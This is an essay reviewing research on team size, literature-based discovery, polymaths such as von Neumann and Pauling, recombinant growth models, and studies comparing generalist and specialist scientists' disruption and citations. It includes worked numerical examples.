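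Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, give a real example. Other researchers had contrasted the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which has six references and scores 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which has 452 references and scores −0.017. Petersen and colleagues also object that Wu's team mostly reported percentile ranks, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny difference can move a paper past millions of others. When they analysed the scores themselves for 7.8 million papers and adjusted for these problems, the effect of team size was very small, and it turned positive at eight or more authors.

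Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also devised a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also much better for distinguishing important work from ordinary work. A Nobel-winning paper outscores an ordinary one about 98 per cent of the time on the new index and 73 per cent on the old one. Papers behind the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year outscore ordinary papers only 26 per cent of the time on the old index.

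But the new index may partly measure popularity. Suppose two papers each cite an earlier work that has 100 citations, and one in twenty of the researchers who cite each paper also cite the earlier work. If the first paper has 1,000 citations and the second has 20, their scores against that reference are 0.86 and 0.15. Prizewinning papers and papers by large teams both have many citations. The number of citations might therefore explain why the index identifies prizewinners so well, though Huang and Xie show that the number of references can't.

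Huang and Xie's criticism is therefore more convincing than their conclusion. The old index can't show that small teams are more disruptive, at least for papers, and it is still unclear whether large teams are. They did not test patents or software, but the same problem could affect patents, which also cite earlier work.

### Connections that no specialist is placed to see

Intel could hire Faggin because Hoff and Mazor knew what expertise they lacked. A team can't recruit for expertise it doesn't know it needs, and adding more specialists from the same field won't help.

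In Raynaud's syndrome, small arteries in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, and the fingers turn white and numb. By the mid-1980s, researchers had reported that some patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells, and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stuck together easily. Other researchers had found that eating fish oil made blood thinner, red cells more flexible and platelets less sticky. Together these findings implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but nobody had connected them.

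Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's in 1986. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and showed that neither citations nor other bibliographic clues would have led a reader to the connection. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published knowledge buried in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. Anyone with a good medical library could have read both sets of articles, but specialists had little reason to because, as *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* points out, each of them sees only part of the relevant research.

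The argument did not prove that fish oil works. Thick blood might be a harmless side effect of Raynaud's, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter. Researchers at Albany Medical College tested the idea on 32 patients and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 46.5 minutes.

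Fish oil seemed to help only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not improve. Among the primary patients who had an attack at the start, five of the eleven on fish oil later had a visit at which the researchers could not bring one on, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. The researchers calculated that this difference was barely statistically significant, but a simpler calculation is less favourable. If the same six patients would have improved whatever they took, chance alone would put at least five of them in the fish-oil group about one time in eight.

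Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, wrote that the trial supported his main point that unconnected literatures can contain new knowledge. That seems fair, since he had come up with a new and testable treatment by reading what others had published, but the trial was too small to settle whether patients should take fish oil.

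Swanson may have made finding such links look easier than it is. A thousand specialities make 499,500 possible pairs, and most pairs probably have nothing useful to offer each other. *EpiphaNet* describes Swanson's search as starting with Raynaud's, moving on to properties of the blood and ending at fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* disputes that he worked this way, and its results suggest how hard it would have been. When a computer ranked subjects by how many intermediate topics they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. Somebody would still have had to judge that fish oil deserved a trial more than most of the subjects ranked above it.

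## How polymaths reach and connect several fields

Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's by reading what specialists in both subjects had published, without becoming a specialist in either. A polymath has to do more, because making discoveries in a field usually takes years of training. If every field took ten years to learn from scratch, someone who started at 18 would reach the frontier of a third field at 48. People who have done it faster mostly did so by reducing how much they had to learn.

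### Shortcuts to a second frontier

Some methods work in many fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) mentions the physicists whose quantitative methods helped launch molecular biology. One of them was Francis Crick, who had a physics degree and had worked on naval mines before he turned to biology in 1947. In 1952 he and two colleagues calculated the pattern that X-rays should make when they scatter off a helix. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a complicated pattern into simple waves and which physicists also apply to sound, light and heat. A year later the result helped Crick and James Watson work out the structure of DNA from X-ray evidence that Rosalind Franklin and others had collected. The discovery still came six years after Crick changed fields, because he also had to learn biochemistry.

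A newcomer also has less to learn in a field that hardly exists yet. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann toured ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, while engineers in Philadelphia were still building it. Electronic computing had no textbooks and few experts. By mid-1945 he had written a report describing the basic design that most computers still use, although much of that design came from the engineers. This advantage lasts only a few years, and nobody can be sure in advance which young fields will matter.

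Another way to save time is to start from a problem and learn only what it requires. In 1945 Linus Pauling, a chemist who had explained how atoms bond, heard a physician describe sickle-cell anaemia. In this disease, red blood cells bend out of shape in the veins, where blood carries less oxygen, and recover when it picks up more. Pauling had studied haemoglobin, the molecule that carries the oxygen, and guessed that it was at fault. His laboratory then only had to test whether patients' haemoglobin differed from other people's. Harvey Itano, a student of Pauling's who had a medical degree, found with colleagues that the patients' haemoglobin moved differently in an electric field. Their 1949 paper was the first to trace a disease to an abnormal molecule. Pauling could ignore nearly all the rest of medicine, but only because he already knew enough to guess the cause.

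Finally, polymaths can rely on other people's expertise. Luis Alvarez won a Nobel Prize for his work on subatomic particles. His son Walter, a geologist, had collected clay in Italy from a thin layer that formed when the dinosaurs died out, and wanted to know how long the layer had taken to form. Luis suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives steadily in dust from space. The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found about thirty times as much iridium in the clay as in the rock above and below. In 1980 the four argued that an asteroid had hit the Earth. Luis had to understand his son's question well enough to see that physics could help, but he didn't have to learn to read layers of limestone.

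### How combinations multiply

Each of these discoveries joined things that people already knew separately. Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth around this process in *Recombinant Growth*. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Every success can then be used in later combinations, as the light bulb was in the headlight.

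An essay on the model, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, starts with 100 ideas, which make 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. Researchers test every pair, and 1 per cent turn out to be useful. In the next round they test the new pairs that these discoveries make possible, and so on. Ignoring fractions of an idea, the numbers grow like this:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
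|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth is slow at first and then becomes very fast. But testing a pair takes resources. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economic output of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. Round six would cost less than a tenth of that output, but round seven would cost more than seven years of it.

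With P untested pairs, a research budget R and a cost c per test, the number of useful new ideas in a round is:

new ideas = 0.01 × min(P, R/c)

In the early rounds P is smaller than R/c, so the supply of ideas limits progress. Later R/c is smaller, and adding ideas to the list makes no difference. Weitzman's main point is that the ultimate limit is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

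The model counts every useful idea equally, but a light bulb is valuable mainly because it is better than a candle. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) therefore gives each combination a random quality and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. After K tries, the chance that the next combination is better than all the previous ones is about 1 in K. For many common distributions of quality, improvements become so rare that growth isn't steady even if the number of combinations tried grows exponentially. But if N ingredients can be combined in any way, there are 2^N possible recipes, and when N grows at a constant percentage rate, the number of recipes grows fast enough to keep growth steady.

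Nobody could test 2^N recipes, so people must dismiss nearly all of them without a trial. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that sterile combinations never entered his mind. If a researcher's judgement raises the share of tests that succeed from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the same budget produces twice as many discoveries. Someone who understands two fields can probably better judge which connections between them are worth testing, and this may matter more than the number of connections they could try.

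### Counting the intersections

Robin Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that someone who knows N fields can look for connections between N(N − 1)/2 pairs of fields. Hanson moved from physics to artificial intelligence research and then to economics, and he says that most of his contributions apply knowledge from one field to another.

Suppose that a first field takes eight years to learn and each further one takes four, because some tools carry over. Someone who starts at 18 would progress as follows:

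| Fields | Years of learning | Age | Pairs of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 26 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 38 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 42 | 10 |

Going from three fields to five takes half as much time again and more than triples the number of pairs.

However, most pairs of fields may have no connection worth finding. When Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind, his fellow economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. If one pair in ten has a connection worth finding, someone with three pairs has a 27 per cent chance of having at least one such pair, and someone with ten pairs has a 65 per cent chance. If only one pair in a hundred does, the chances fall to 3 and 10 per cent. Even when two fields do have such a connection, each may contain thousands of ideas, so someone who knows both could spend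 a career without finding it.

Five specialists could also cover the same ten pairs of fields after eight years instead of 24. Their training would take 40 years in total, and none of them would know both fields in any pair, but they could start work while the polymath was still learning a second field.

Four years may also be too short to reveal what a newcomer has misunderstood. Hanson argues that applying one field's established ideas to another goes wrong less often than dissenting from within a field. It can still go wrong, as it did later in Pauling's career. In the 1970s he and a Scottish surgeon reported that patients with terminal cancer lived several times longer if they took large doses of vitamin C. They had used the records of earlier patients for comparison, and those patients may have been sicker to begin with. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic then randomly assigned patients to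 vitamin C or a placebo and found no benefit. Pauling knew the chemistry of vitamin C as well as anyone, but cancer researchers had more experience of how easily such comparisons mislead.

In *Polymaths Are Late Bloomers*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that polymaths do their best work later than specialists. He feels his stamina and speed declining, but each field he knows makes the next one easier to learn and gives him more examples and analogies to draw on. He also has a better sense of which connections nobody has tried. The table fits this, since seven of the ten pairs come after the age of 34, which is also the age at which Hanson began his doctorate in economics.

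He offers this as a hypothesis from his own experience and says he has seen no data to confirm it. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias suggested instead that polymaths may need the extra years to gain enough status for a new field to take them seriously. Hanson was less certain in his interview with Henry Oliver, *Robin Hanson, interview*. Asked whether people with the standing of a professor in two fields would tend to be late bloomers, he answered, "Maybe, I'm not so sure." Von Neumann, at least, started early, publishing a founding paper of game theory, the mathematics of strategy, when he was 24.

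### Did von Neumann overcome the burden?

People often cite von Neumann as proof that enough ability can overcome the burden of knowledge. He wrote more than 150 papers, about 60 in pure mathematics, 20 in physics and 60 in applied mathematics, including statistics, game theory and computing. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a recent biography presents the legend in its strongest form, crediting him with inventing the digital computer and saying that he could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at six. It also says that when his friend Herman Goldstine tested his memory by asking how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, von Neumann recited the book for ten or fifteen minutes until Goldstine had to stop him.

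The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argues in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that much of this is exaggerated. He traces the story about division to a popular book from 2007. Its author had probably misremembered a biography by Norman Macrae, who mentions a belief that the adult von Neumann could multiply such numbers and calls it half wrong. Macrae also reports that von Neumann had memorized the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to improve his English.

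Hoel puts more weight on von Neumann's education. Von Neumann grew up in a rich Budapest family with governesses and private teachers. The mathematician Michael Fekete tutored him throughout his eight years at secondary school and co-wrote his first paper. Macrae attributes von Neumann's startling mental calculation to a large store of memorised constants and equations, which would mean that some of his apparent speed came from knowledge.

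Hoel also thinks that people credit von Neumann with other people's ideas. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who built ENIAC, had already planned much of its successor, including a single memory for both data and program. Von Neumann wrote up the plan in more abstract terms, and Goldstine distributed it with only von Neumann's name on it. Hoel has since acknowledged evidence that von Neumann probably added at least one new element. Similarly, von Neumann developed the theory of cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, from a suggestion by Stanisław Ulam.

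Von Neumann's education makes the legend much less believable, but it can't explain everything. His two brothers had the same parents and heard the same learned conversation at dinner, and neither became a notable mathematician. Fekete began tutoring him because a teacher had noticed his talent, so he had at least some of his ability before he received the best of his teaching. Eugene Wigner, who had the same mathematics teacher and later won a Nobel Prize, recalled that von Neumann already had an astonishing grasp of advanced mathematics at 12.

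A better reason to doubt that von Neumann overcame the burden of long study is that he often avoided it by working in young fields. Quantum mechanics was about two years old when he began to give it a rigorous mathematical form. Game theory had only a few earlier papers, and electronic computing had almost none. In all three, he used much the same skill to turn a loose idea into exact mathematics and follow it further than anyone else had. His career is good evidence that a very able person can enter several young fields with one powerful method, but it is only weak evidence that ability could make up for decades of study in several mature fields.

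### The decline of the polymath

Peter Burke's *The Polymath* (2020) follows 500 Western polymaths over about six centuries. It covers the "Renaissance man" of 1400 to 1600, the "monsters of erudition" of the seventeenth century, the "man of letters" of 1700 to 1850, and then an age of "territoriality", in which scholars defended the boundaries of their disciplines.

Burke thinks crises of knowledge push scholars to specialise. According to UnHerd, the seventeenth century was a golden age for polymaths because explorers, new scientific methods, journals and the post gave them so much to learn and discuss. The same developments then produced more knowledge than anyone could absorb. Over the next two centuries, intellectuals divided into specialists, who knew a narrow subject in depth, and popularisers, who had a shallow knowledge of many subjects.

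Universities later made the division harder to cross. In 1948 Michael Polanyi, the chemist who wrote about tacit knowledge, told the University of Manchester that he wanted to switch to philosophy, and it let him. According to UnHerd, it is hard to imagine a chemistry professor doing this today. In *Polymaths are back from the dead*, Hoel (2025) quotes Burke as saying that he could not identify any polymath born after 1960. Hoel can think of a few but mostly agrees, and he expects artificial intelligence to revive polymaths.

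The historian Burke chose his 500 polymaths by reputation and did not require discoveries in several fields, so his list can't measure the decline. Reputations also take time to build, and someone born in 1965 was only 55 when the book came out. If Hanson is right that polymaths peak late, many of that generation had yet to do their best work.

Early polymaths also moved between fewer separate fields than it now seems. As a review in The Critic points out, the word "polymath" meant little before disciplines existed. A seventeenth-century scholar could write about optics, music and fossils without changing profession. In another review, the historian Dmitri Levitin notes that historians complained about overspecialisation from the 1890s to the 1990s. In a recent case, those complaining had misread their own data, and historians had in fact begun to study longer periods. Complaints alone are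 therefore poor evidence that specialisation has increased. Benjamin Jones's finding that lone inventors became less likely to switch fields supports Burke's account better, though it covers only the last quarter of the twentieth century.

### What it costs to change fields

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work. The team, which includes Benjamin Jones, compared the journals that each new paper cites with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. The size of the move, or pivot, is one minus the similarity of the two lists:

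pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b list how often the old and new work cites each journal. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited only one physics journal, and a new paper cites that journal six times and a biology journal eight times. The similarity is 6/√(6² + 8²), or 0.6, so the pivot is 0.4. A paper that cites none of the journals the author cited before has a pivot of 1.

Hill and colleagues applied this to 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020. About 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. They also found a penalty for larger pivots in 1.8 million patents, and it has grown over the decades.

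Researchers might change direction because their work is already going badly, so the move itself may not cause a later fall in impact. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had built on a paper that was later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that had little to do with their own ability. These researchers moved farther than similar colleagues, and the impact of their work fell. The penalty also appeared in 2020 across some 95,500 papers on COVID-19, a subject that drew in people from many fields.

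A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, questioned the use of journals instead of fields and thought the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. The first concern seems minor, because the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues used 154 broad fields instead of some 40,000 journals, though far fewer papers then counted as large pivots. The second matters more for polymaths. Someone who has worked in a new field for several years is no longer pivoting by this measure, so the results mostly show the penalty for entering a field, not whether people who persist eventually do better than if they had stayed in their old one.

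Changing fields early, before building up expertise to lose, might be less of a setback. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. More than a third came from people whose last degree was in a different subject. After adjusting for grades and other differences, the average move reduced an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15 per cent, about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Among enrolled students, those who had changed subject graduated at a rate about 11 per cent lower at any given time than those who had not.

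Outsiders who were admitted despite the penalty published about as much as the others admitted, received about as many citations and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year. If admissions committees had been wrongly rejecting good outsiders, those who got in should have done better than everyone else, so this result gives little reason to think the committees were prejudiced. However, it covers only early careers, and most of the moves were between closely related fields. Even among the larger moves, a common one was from physics to astronomy.

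### How fields treat outsiders

Hanson thinks academic fields neglect work that connects them. Experts in one field often know only the simplified public version of another and reject arguments that use the expert version. When two fields hold a joint conference, they invite the most prestigious people from each and seldom anyone who specialises in the overlap. In *Toward a University Department of Generalists*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that each field wants the other to pay for joint work and expects a generalist to do as much good work in it as someone who works only in that field.

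His remedy, which he described to Oliver, is a department that admits only people who could have earned a permanent post in each of two quite different fields. Academics tend to suspect that people who work between fields are trying to escape judgement, and this higher standard would counter that suspicion.

Journals may be more open to work that mixes fields than Hanson suggests. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) finds only modest links between mixing fields and reviewers' verdicts, and some kinds of mixing go with better reviews. Journals that describe themselves as interdisciplinary gave higher ratings to both kinds of mixing the study measured. In doctoral admissions, a recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty for changing subject, though the estimate is uncertain.

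Some resistance to outsiders' ideas is useful, because outsiders are often wrong. Many palaeontologists doubted the Alvarezes' asteroid hypothesis for a decade, until geologists identified a crater of the right age and size in Mexico. Cancer specialists were just as sceptical of Pauling's claim that vitamin C could treat cancer, and trials proved them right. Both ideas came from Nobel laureates working outside their own fields, and only new evidence showed which was right.

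## Whether breadth or depth produces more

Successes such as Alvarez's asteroid hypothesis and failures such as Pauling's claims about vitamin C are both easy to find, so examples can't show whether breadth usually helps. Several teams have compared thousands or millions of researchers. The teams reached different answers, partly because they define breadth differently.

### Who counts as broad?

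A simple measure of breadth is the share of a researcher's papers that fall in their most common field. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues sort papers into 292 fields, such as organic chemistry and discrete mathematics. They call someone with at least half their papers in one field a "hedgehog", or specialist, and anyone else a "fox", or generalist.

This treats all fields as equally far apart. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, take distance into account. In their scheme, the distance between two topics is 0 if they are the same, 1/3 if they belong to the same subfield, 2/3 if they share only a broad field such as chemistry, and 1 otherwise. Breadth is then:

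B = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ d(i, j)

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's work on topic i, and d(i, j) is the distance between topics i and j. B is the average distance between two pieces of work picked at random. The two measures can disagree, as they do for these imaginary chemists with ten papers each (treating each subject as one topic):

| | Papers | Largest share | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 in organic, 3 in inorganic and 3 in physical chemistry | 0.4 (generalist) | 0.44 |
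| Ben | 6 in organic chemistry, 4 in economics | 0.6 (specialist) | 0.48 |

Anna counts as a generalist although she has never worked outside chemistry, while Ben counts as a specialist although he also works in economics. Measured by the distance between the subjects each works on, Ben is slightly broader.

Neither measure can identify a polymath. Someone with forty papers in each of three fields gets the same score as someone with one paper in each. Luis Alvarez would count as a specialist, because nearly all his papers were about physics. Nee and colleagues partly solve this by measuring depth separately. They count an author's recent papers in the subfield of a new paper, giving more weight to the latest ones. An author can therefore score as both broad and deep. But counting papers still doesn't show whether someone has made the discoveries expected of a polymath.

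Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measure how quickly people enter new fields. The number of fields a researcher has published in, F, grows with the number of papers, N, roughly as:

F ∝ N^β

A person with a higher β (beta) keeps moving into new fields. It is 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, and 0.23 for the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi. If both started with one field, Simon would have worked in about 28 fields after a hundred papers and Abbiendi in about three. Simon won the highest prizes in both economics and computer science, so he was a polymath in the strict sense. But a single paper is enough to add a field, so someone could have an equally high β without making an important discovery in any field.

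### Narrower papers, wider references

A paper's breadth can also change differently from the breadth of the works it cites. Nee and colleagues sampled 500 papers a year from each of six fields between 2010 and 2025. From 2010 to 2022, teams grew by about 37 per cent, while the topics within a paper moved closer together by 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1. The change was larger in engineering, where the average team grew from 2.3 people in the early 2010s to 4 in 2023–2025, and the breadth of a paper fell from 0.54 to 0.48.

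Meanwhile, the works that papers cited stayed the same or became slightly more varied. Even a narrow question can require methods from several fields. An engineer who studies one kind of battery may cite chemists, physicists and statisticians.

Studies disagree on whether researchers have become narrower. Risha and colleagues find that the share of generalists fell from about 49 per cent in the 1960s to 36 per cent in the 2010s. Lin and colleagues find a decline in all ten disciplines they examined, especially in the natural sciences. Nee and colleagues, however, find little change in the breadth of established researchers between the early 2010s and 2019–2022.

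The difference in periods explains some of this, since a slow decline may not show up in a decade. The choice of papers may explain more. Risha and colleagues count only the papers on which a person was first author, while Nee and colleagues count everything the person co-wrote. When co-written papers count, a statistician who does the same analysis for doctors and engineers will seem to become broader as teams grow. The first-author figures are therefore better evidence about what individuals know, but they are weakened by applying a modern list of fields to papers from the 1960s, when some of those fields were not yet separate.

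Nee and colleagues also examined whether generative AI had started to make researchers broader. Papers from 2023 to 2025 showed no clear break from earlier trends, and subfields that were already close to AI changed no differently from the rest. This is an early test, since researchers would have started many of those projects before they had capable AI tools.

### Do generalists do more original work?

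Risha and colleagues compared 3.2 million papers by teams made up entirely of generalists or entirely of specialists. They focused on interdisciplinary teams to learn whether it is better for one person to know several fields or for that knowledge to be spread among several people. Generalist teams were 31 per cent more likely to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for disruption, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. If five in every hundred papers by specialist teams reached that level, about 6.5 in every hundred by generalist teams would. The comparison adjusts for team size, year and the average length of members' careers.

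The result fits the idea that specialists from different fields have trouble understanding one another. Only 2 per cent of generalist teams had members with identical fields, so most still brought together people with different knowledge. But the disruption index gives lower scores to papers with long reference lists, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this, so specialist teams may score lower simply because they cite more. The study is also weak evidence about polymaths, since it counts anyone who wrote three papers in three different fields as a generalist.

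Lin and colleagues, the same four researchers, tracked the careers of 87,419 scientists who had published for at least forty years and divided them into four equal groups by β. At every career stage, the broadest quarter were more likely than the narrowest to write highly disruptive papers. Late in their careers, the broadest quarter wrote such papers about as often as the narrowest had at the start.

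This is some of the first large-scale evidence on Robin Hanson's suggestion that polymaths bloom late, and it only partly supports him. Disruption fell with age in every group, so generalists did not get better as they accumulated fields. But they remained more disruptive than specialists of the same age, which could make them look like late bloomers.

Generalists also published fewer papers a year, so having a larger share of original papers doesn't necessarily mean they produced more of them. Suppose a specialist writes four papers a year and 5 per cent are highly disruptive, while a generalist writes two and 8 per cent are. The specialist then produces one highly disruptive paper every five years, and the generalist produces one about every six.

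The scientists in this comparison are also an unusual group, making up only about 3 per cent of the larger data set. Generalists whose moves went badly may have left research long before forty years had passed. The generalists who stayed also wrote more papers alone, and single-author papers tend to score higher for disruption.

Lin and colleagues doubt that generalists do better simply because they know more fields, since papers that cite more fields are less disruptive. They suggest instead that entering a new field makes people less attached to what they learned as students. The work that generalists cite most often tends to be work they encountered later in their careers, which supports this explanation. However, papers that cite more fields usually have more references, so they could score lower because of the flaw in the disruption index. The flaw is less likely to explain the whole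 advantage of generalist teams, which still scored higher than specialist teams that cited the same number of fields.

### What earns citations

The advantage of depth is clearer in citations. Nee and colleagues picked one author at random from each of 959 papers and looked at what that person had published in the previous five years. They divided the paper's citations over about four years by the average for similar papers. An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with an 8.2 per cent increase in one plus this ratio, or about 16 per cent more citations for a paper with average citations (a ratio of 1).

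The same increase in breadth went with only a 1.8 per cent rise, with a plausible range from a fall of 4.7 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent. The data therefore don't show a return to breadth, but they can't rule out one as large as the estimated return to depth. After adjustment, a typical paper by a shallow author had 0.45 times the average citations if the author was narrow and 0.48 times if the author was broad. For deep authors, the figures were 0.62 and 0.67. All four are below 1 because a few highly cited papers pull the average up.

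The broad and deep authors were the closest to polymaths in any of these studies, and they did best. But their depth was in the paper's subfield, and they may have done nothing notable elsewhere. Experience in a subfield also brings contacts and funding, which attract citations too. The link with depth weakened when Nee and colleagues asked only whether a paper was among the most cited 10%, so depth may do more to make a paper moderately successful than to make it a great success.

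The most cited papers seem to need some breadth and some depth. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers and compared how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list with how often it would appear if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, papers that cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* cited *Experientia* more often than chance would predict, and *Life Sciences* less often.

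They then asked two things about each paper. One was whether its typical pair of journals was more conventional than in most papers. The other was whether its most unusual pairs were rarer than chance would predict. This is the percentage of papers from the 1990s that were among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years:

| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
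| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that added something unusual to a very conventional base were the most likely to be highly cited, but only 6.7 per cent of papers did this. Uzzi and colleagues compare them to *On the Origin of Species*, which Charles Darwin began with familiar facts about breeding animals. The pattern held across periods and most kinds of science, but it doesn't show that the unusual combination caused the success. Talented or well-funded groups may be more likely both to look outside their field and to write highly cited papers.

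An author also doesn't need to know many fields to cite an unusual pair of works. A specialist might need only one idea from another field, and could get it from a colleague. Teams of three or more cited unusual pairs in 49.7 per cent of their papers, compared with 36.1 per cent for people writing alone, and their references were otherwise just as conventional. This supports combining fields, but the knowledge doesn't necessarily have to belong to one person.

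### The early years of top performers

Breadth might matter most before a career begins. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 adult top performers, including athletes, chess players, composers and scientists. Compared with people just below them, the very best had usually trained in more disciplines when young and had improved more slowly in their main discipline.

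For science, the review relies on comparisons of Nobel laureates with winners of national honours. One compared 45 German laureates with 307 winners of the country's top science award, and another compared 510 laureates with 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the American National Academy of Sciences. The laureates had 0.58 standard deviations more experience of other disciplines, professions or hobbies. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen laureate would have more such experience than a randomly chosen winner of a national honour about 66 per cent of the time. Laureates were also less likely to have won a scholarship as students, and took longer to become professors.

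This finding and the success of mathematics Olympiad medallists can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Güllich and colleagues estimate that the odds of reaching a senior international championship are 49 times as high for athletes who reached a junior one as for other athletes. Most senior competitors still come from the second group because it is so much larger.

The main objection is that studying only successful people can create patterns that don't exist in the wider population. Suppose that scientists get a whole number score from 0 to 10 for early success and another for later work, that every score is equally likely, and that the two are unrelated. A national award requires a total of at least 16, and a Nobel Prize also requires a 10 for later work. An award winner who scored 6 for early success must have scored 10 for later work, and so also wins a Nobel. An award winner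 who scored 10 for early success needed only 6 for later work, so just one in five of this group wins a Nobel. Among award winners, a slow start seems to help, though it makes no difference to the quality of anyone's later work.

Early breadth could look helpful for the same reason. If it makes recognition harder to get, the broad people who get it anyway must be unusually good. The researcher Michel Nivard raised this kind of objection to the finding about early performance, calling the finding "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, 2025). The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations in which selection alone weakens or reverses the apparent effect of early advantages, and finds similar patterns in real data from chess and athletics.

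Güllich and colleagues answer a related objection by arguing that neither a narrow range of performance nor the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme would make early success look harmful. They may be right, but selection of the kind in the example can make it look harmful. Their evidence therefore gives little reason to advise a keen young physicist to take up the flute. It is even weaker evidence about polymaths, because having an early hobby is very different from making a discovery in a second field.

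Güllich and colleagues also describe research on "hot streaks", periods when a scientist, artist or film director produces several of their best works close together. People tended to work in a variety of areas for some years before a streak began. Breadth may help someone find a subject to specialize in.

### Fast and slow fields

Breadth may produce more in some circumstances and depth in others, a difference that comparisons across all of science could hide. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) tested this in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* using the influx of Soviet mathematics around 1990, which affected some subfields far more than others.

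Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields during the 1980s. Generalists had spread their papers at least roughly as widely as someone with half in each of two subfields. The researchers measured output by counting papers, giving more weight to those with more citations.

After 1989, specialists' output relative to generalists' fell by 22 per cent in the subfields where the Soviets had contributed less and rose by about 43 per cent in those where they had contributed most. The change in these fast-moving subfields came more from generalists' losses than from specialists' gains. Generalists in them fell 37 per cent behind their counterparts in slower subfields, and specialists pulled 16 per cent ahead of theirs.

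Teodoridis and colleagues attribute this to where new combinations of ideas come from. In a slow field, specialists have already tried most of the promising combinations of local ideas, so it helps to bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast field, new local ideas keep arriving, and someone who knows the field well can see sooner how to use them. A generalist, who has to keep up with several fields at once, falls behind. Other researchers notice, which also makes it harder for generalists to find collaborators. In the fast subfields, generalists' number of collaborators fell by 31 per cent compared with generalists elsewhere, while specialists' number rose.

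This is the strongest evidence in the debate, because the mathematicians had become specialists or generalists before they knew the Soviet Union would collapse. The two groups had not been diverging before then. The effects were slightly larger among 2,038 pairs of mathematicians with similar earlier records, and they held in Japan, where few if any Soviet mathematicians emigrated.

It is better evidence about fast fields than about slow ones. The pace of the slower subfields hardly changed in 1989, so it isn't obvious why generalists started to do better there. Perhaps they were bringing in Soviet ideas from neighbouring subfields, in which case their advantage depended on changes in those subfields.

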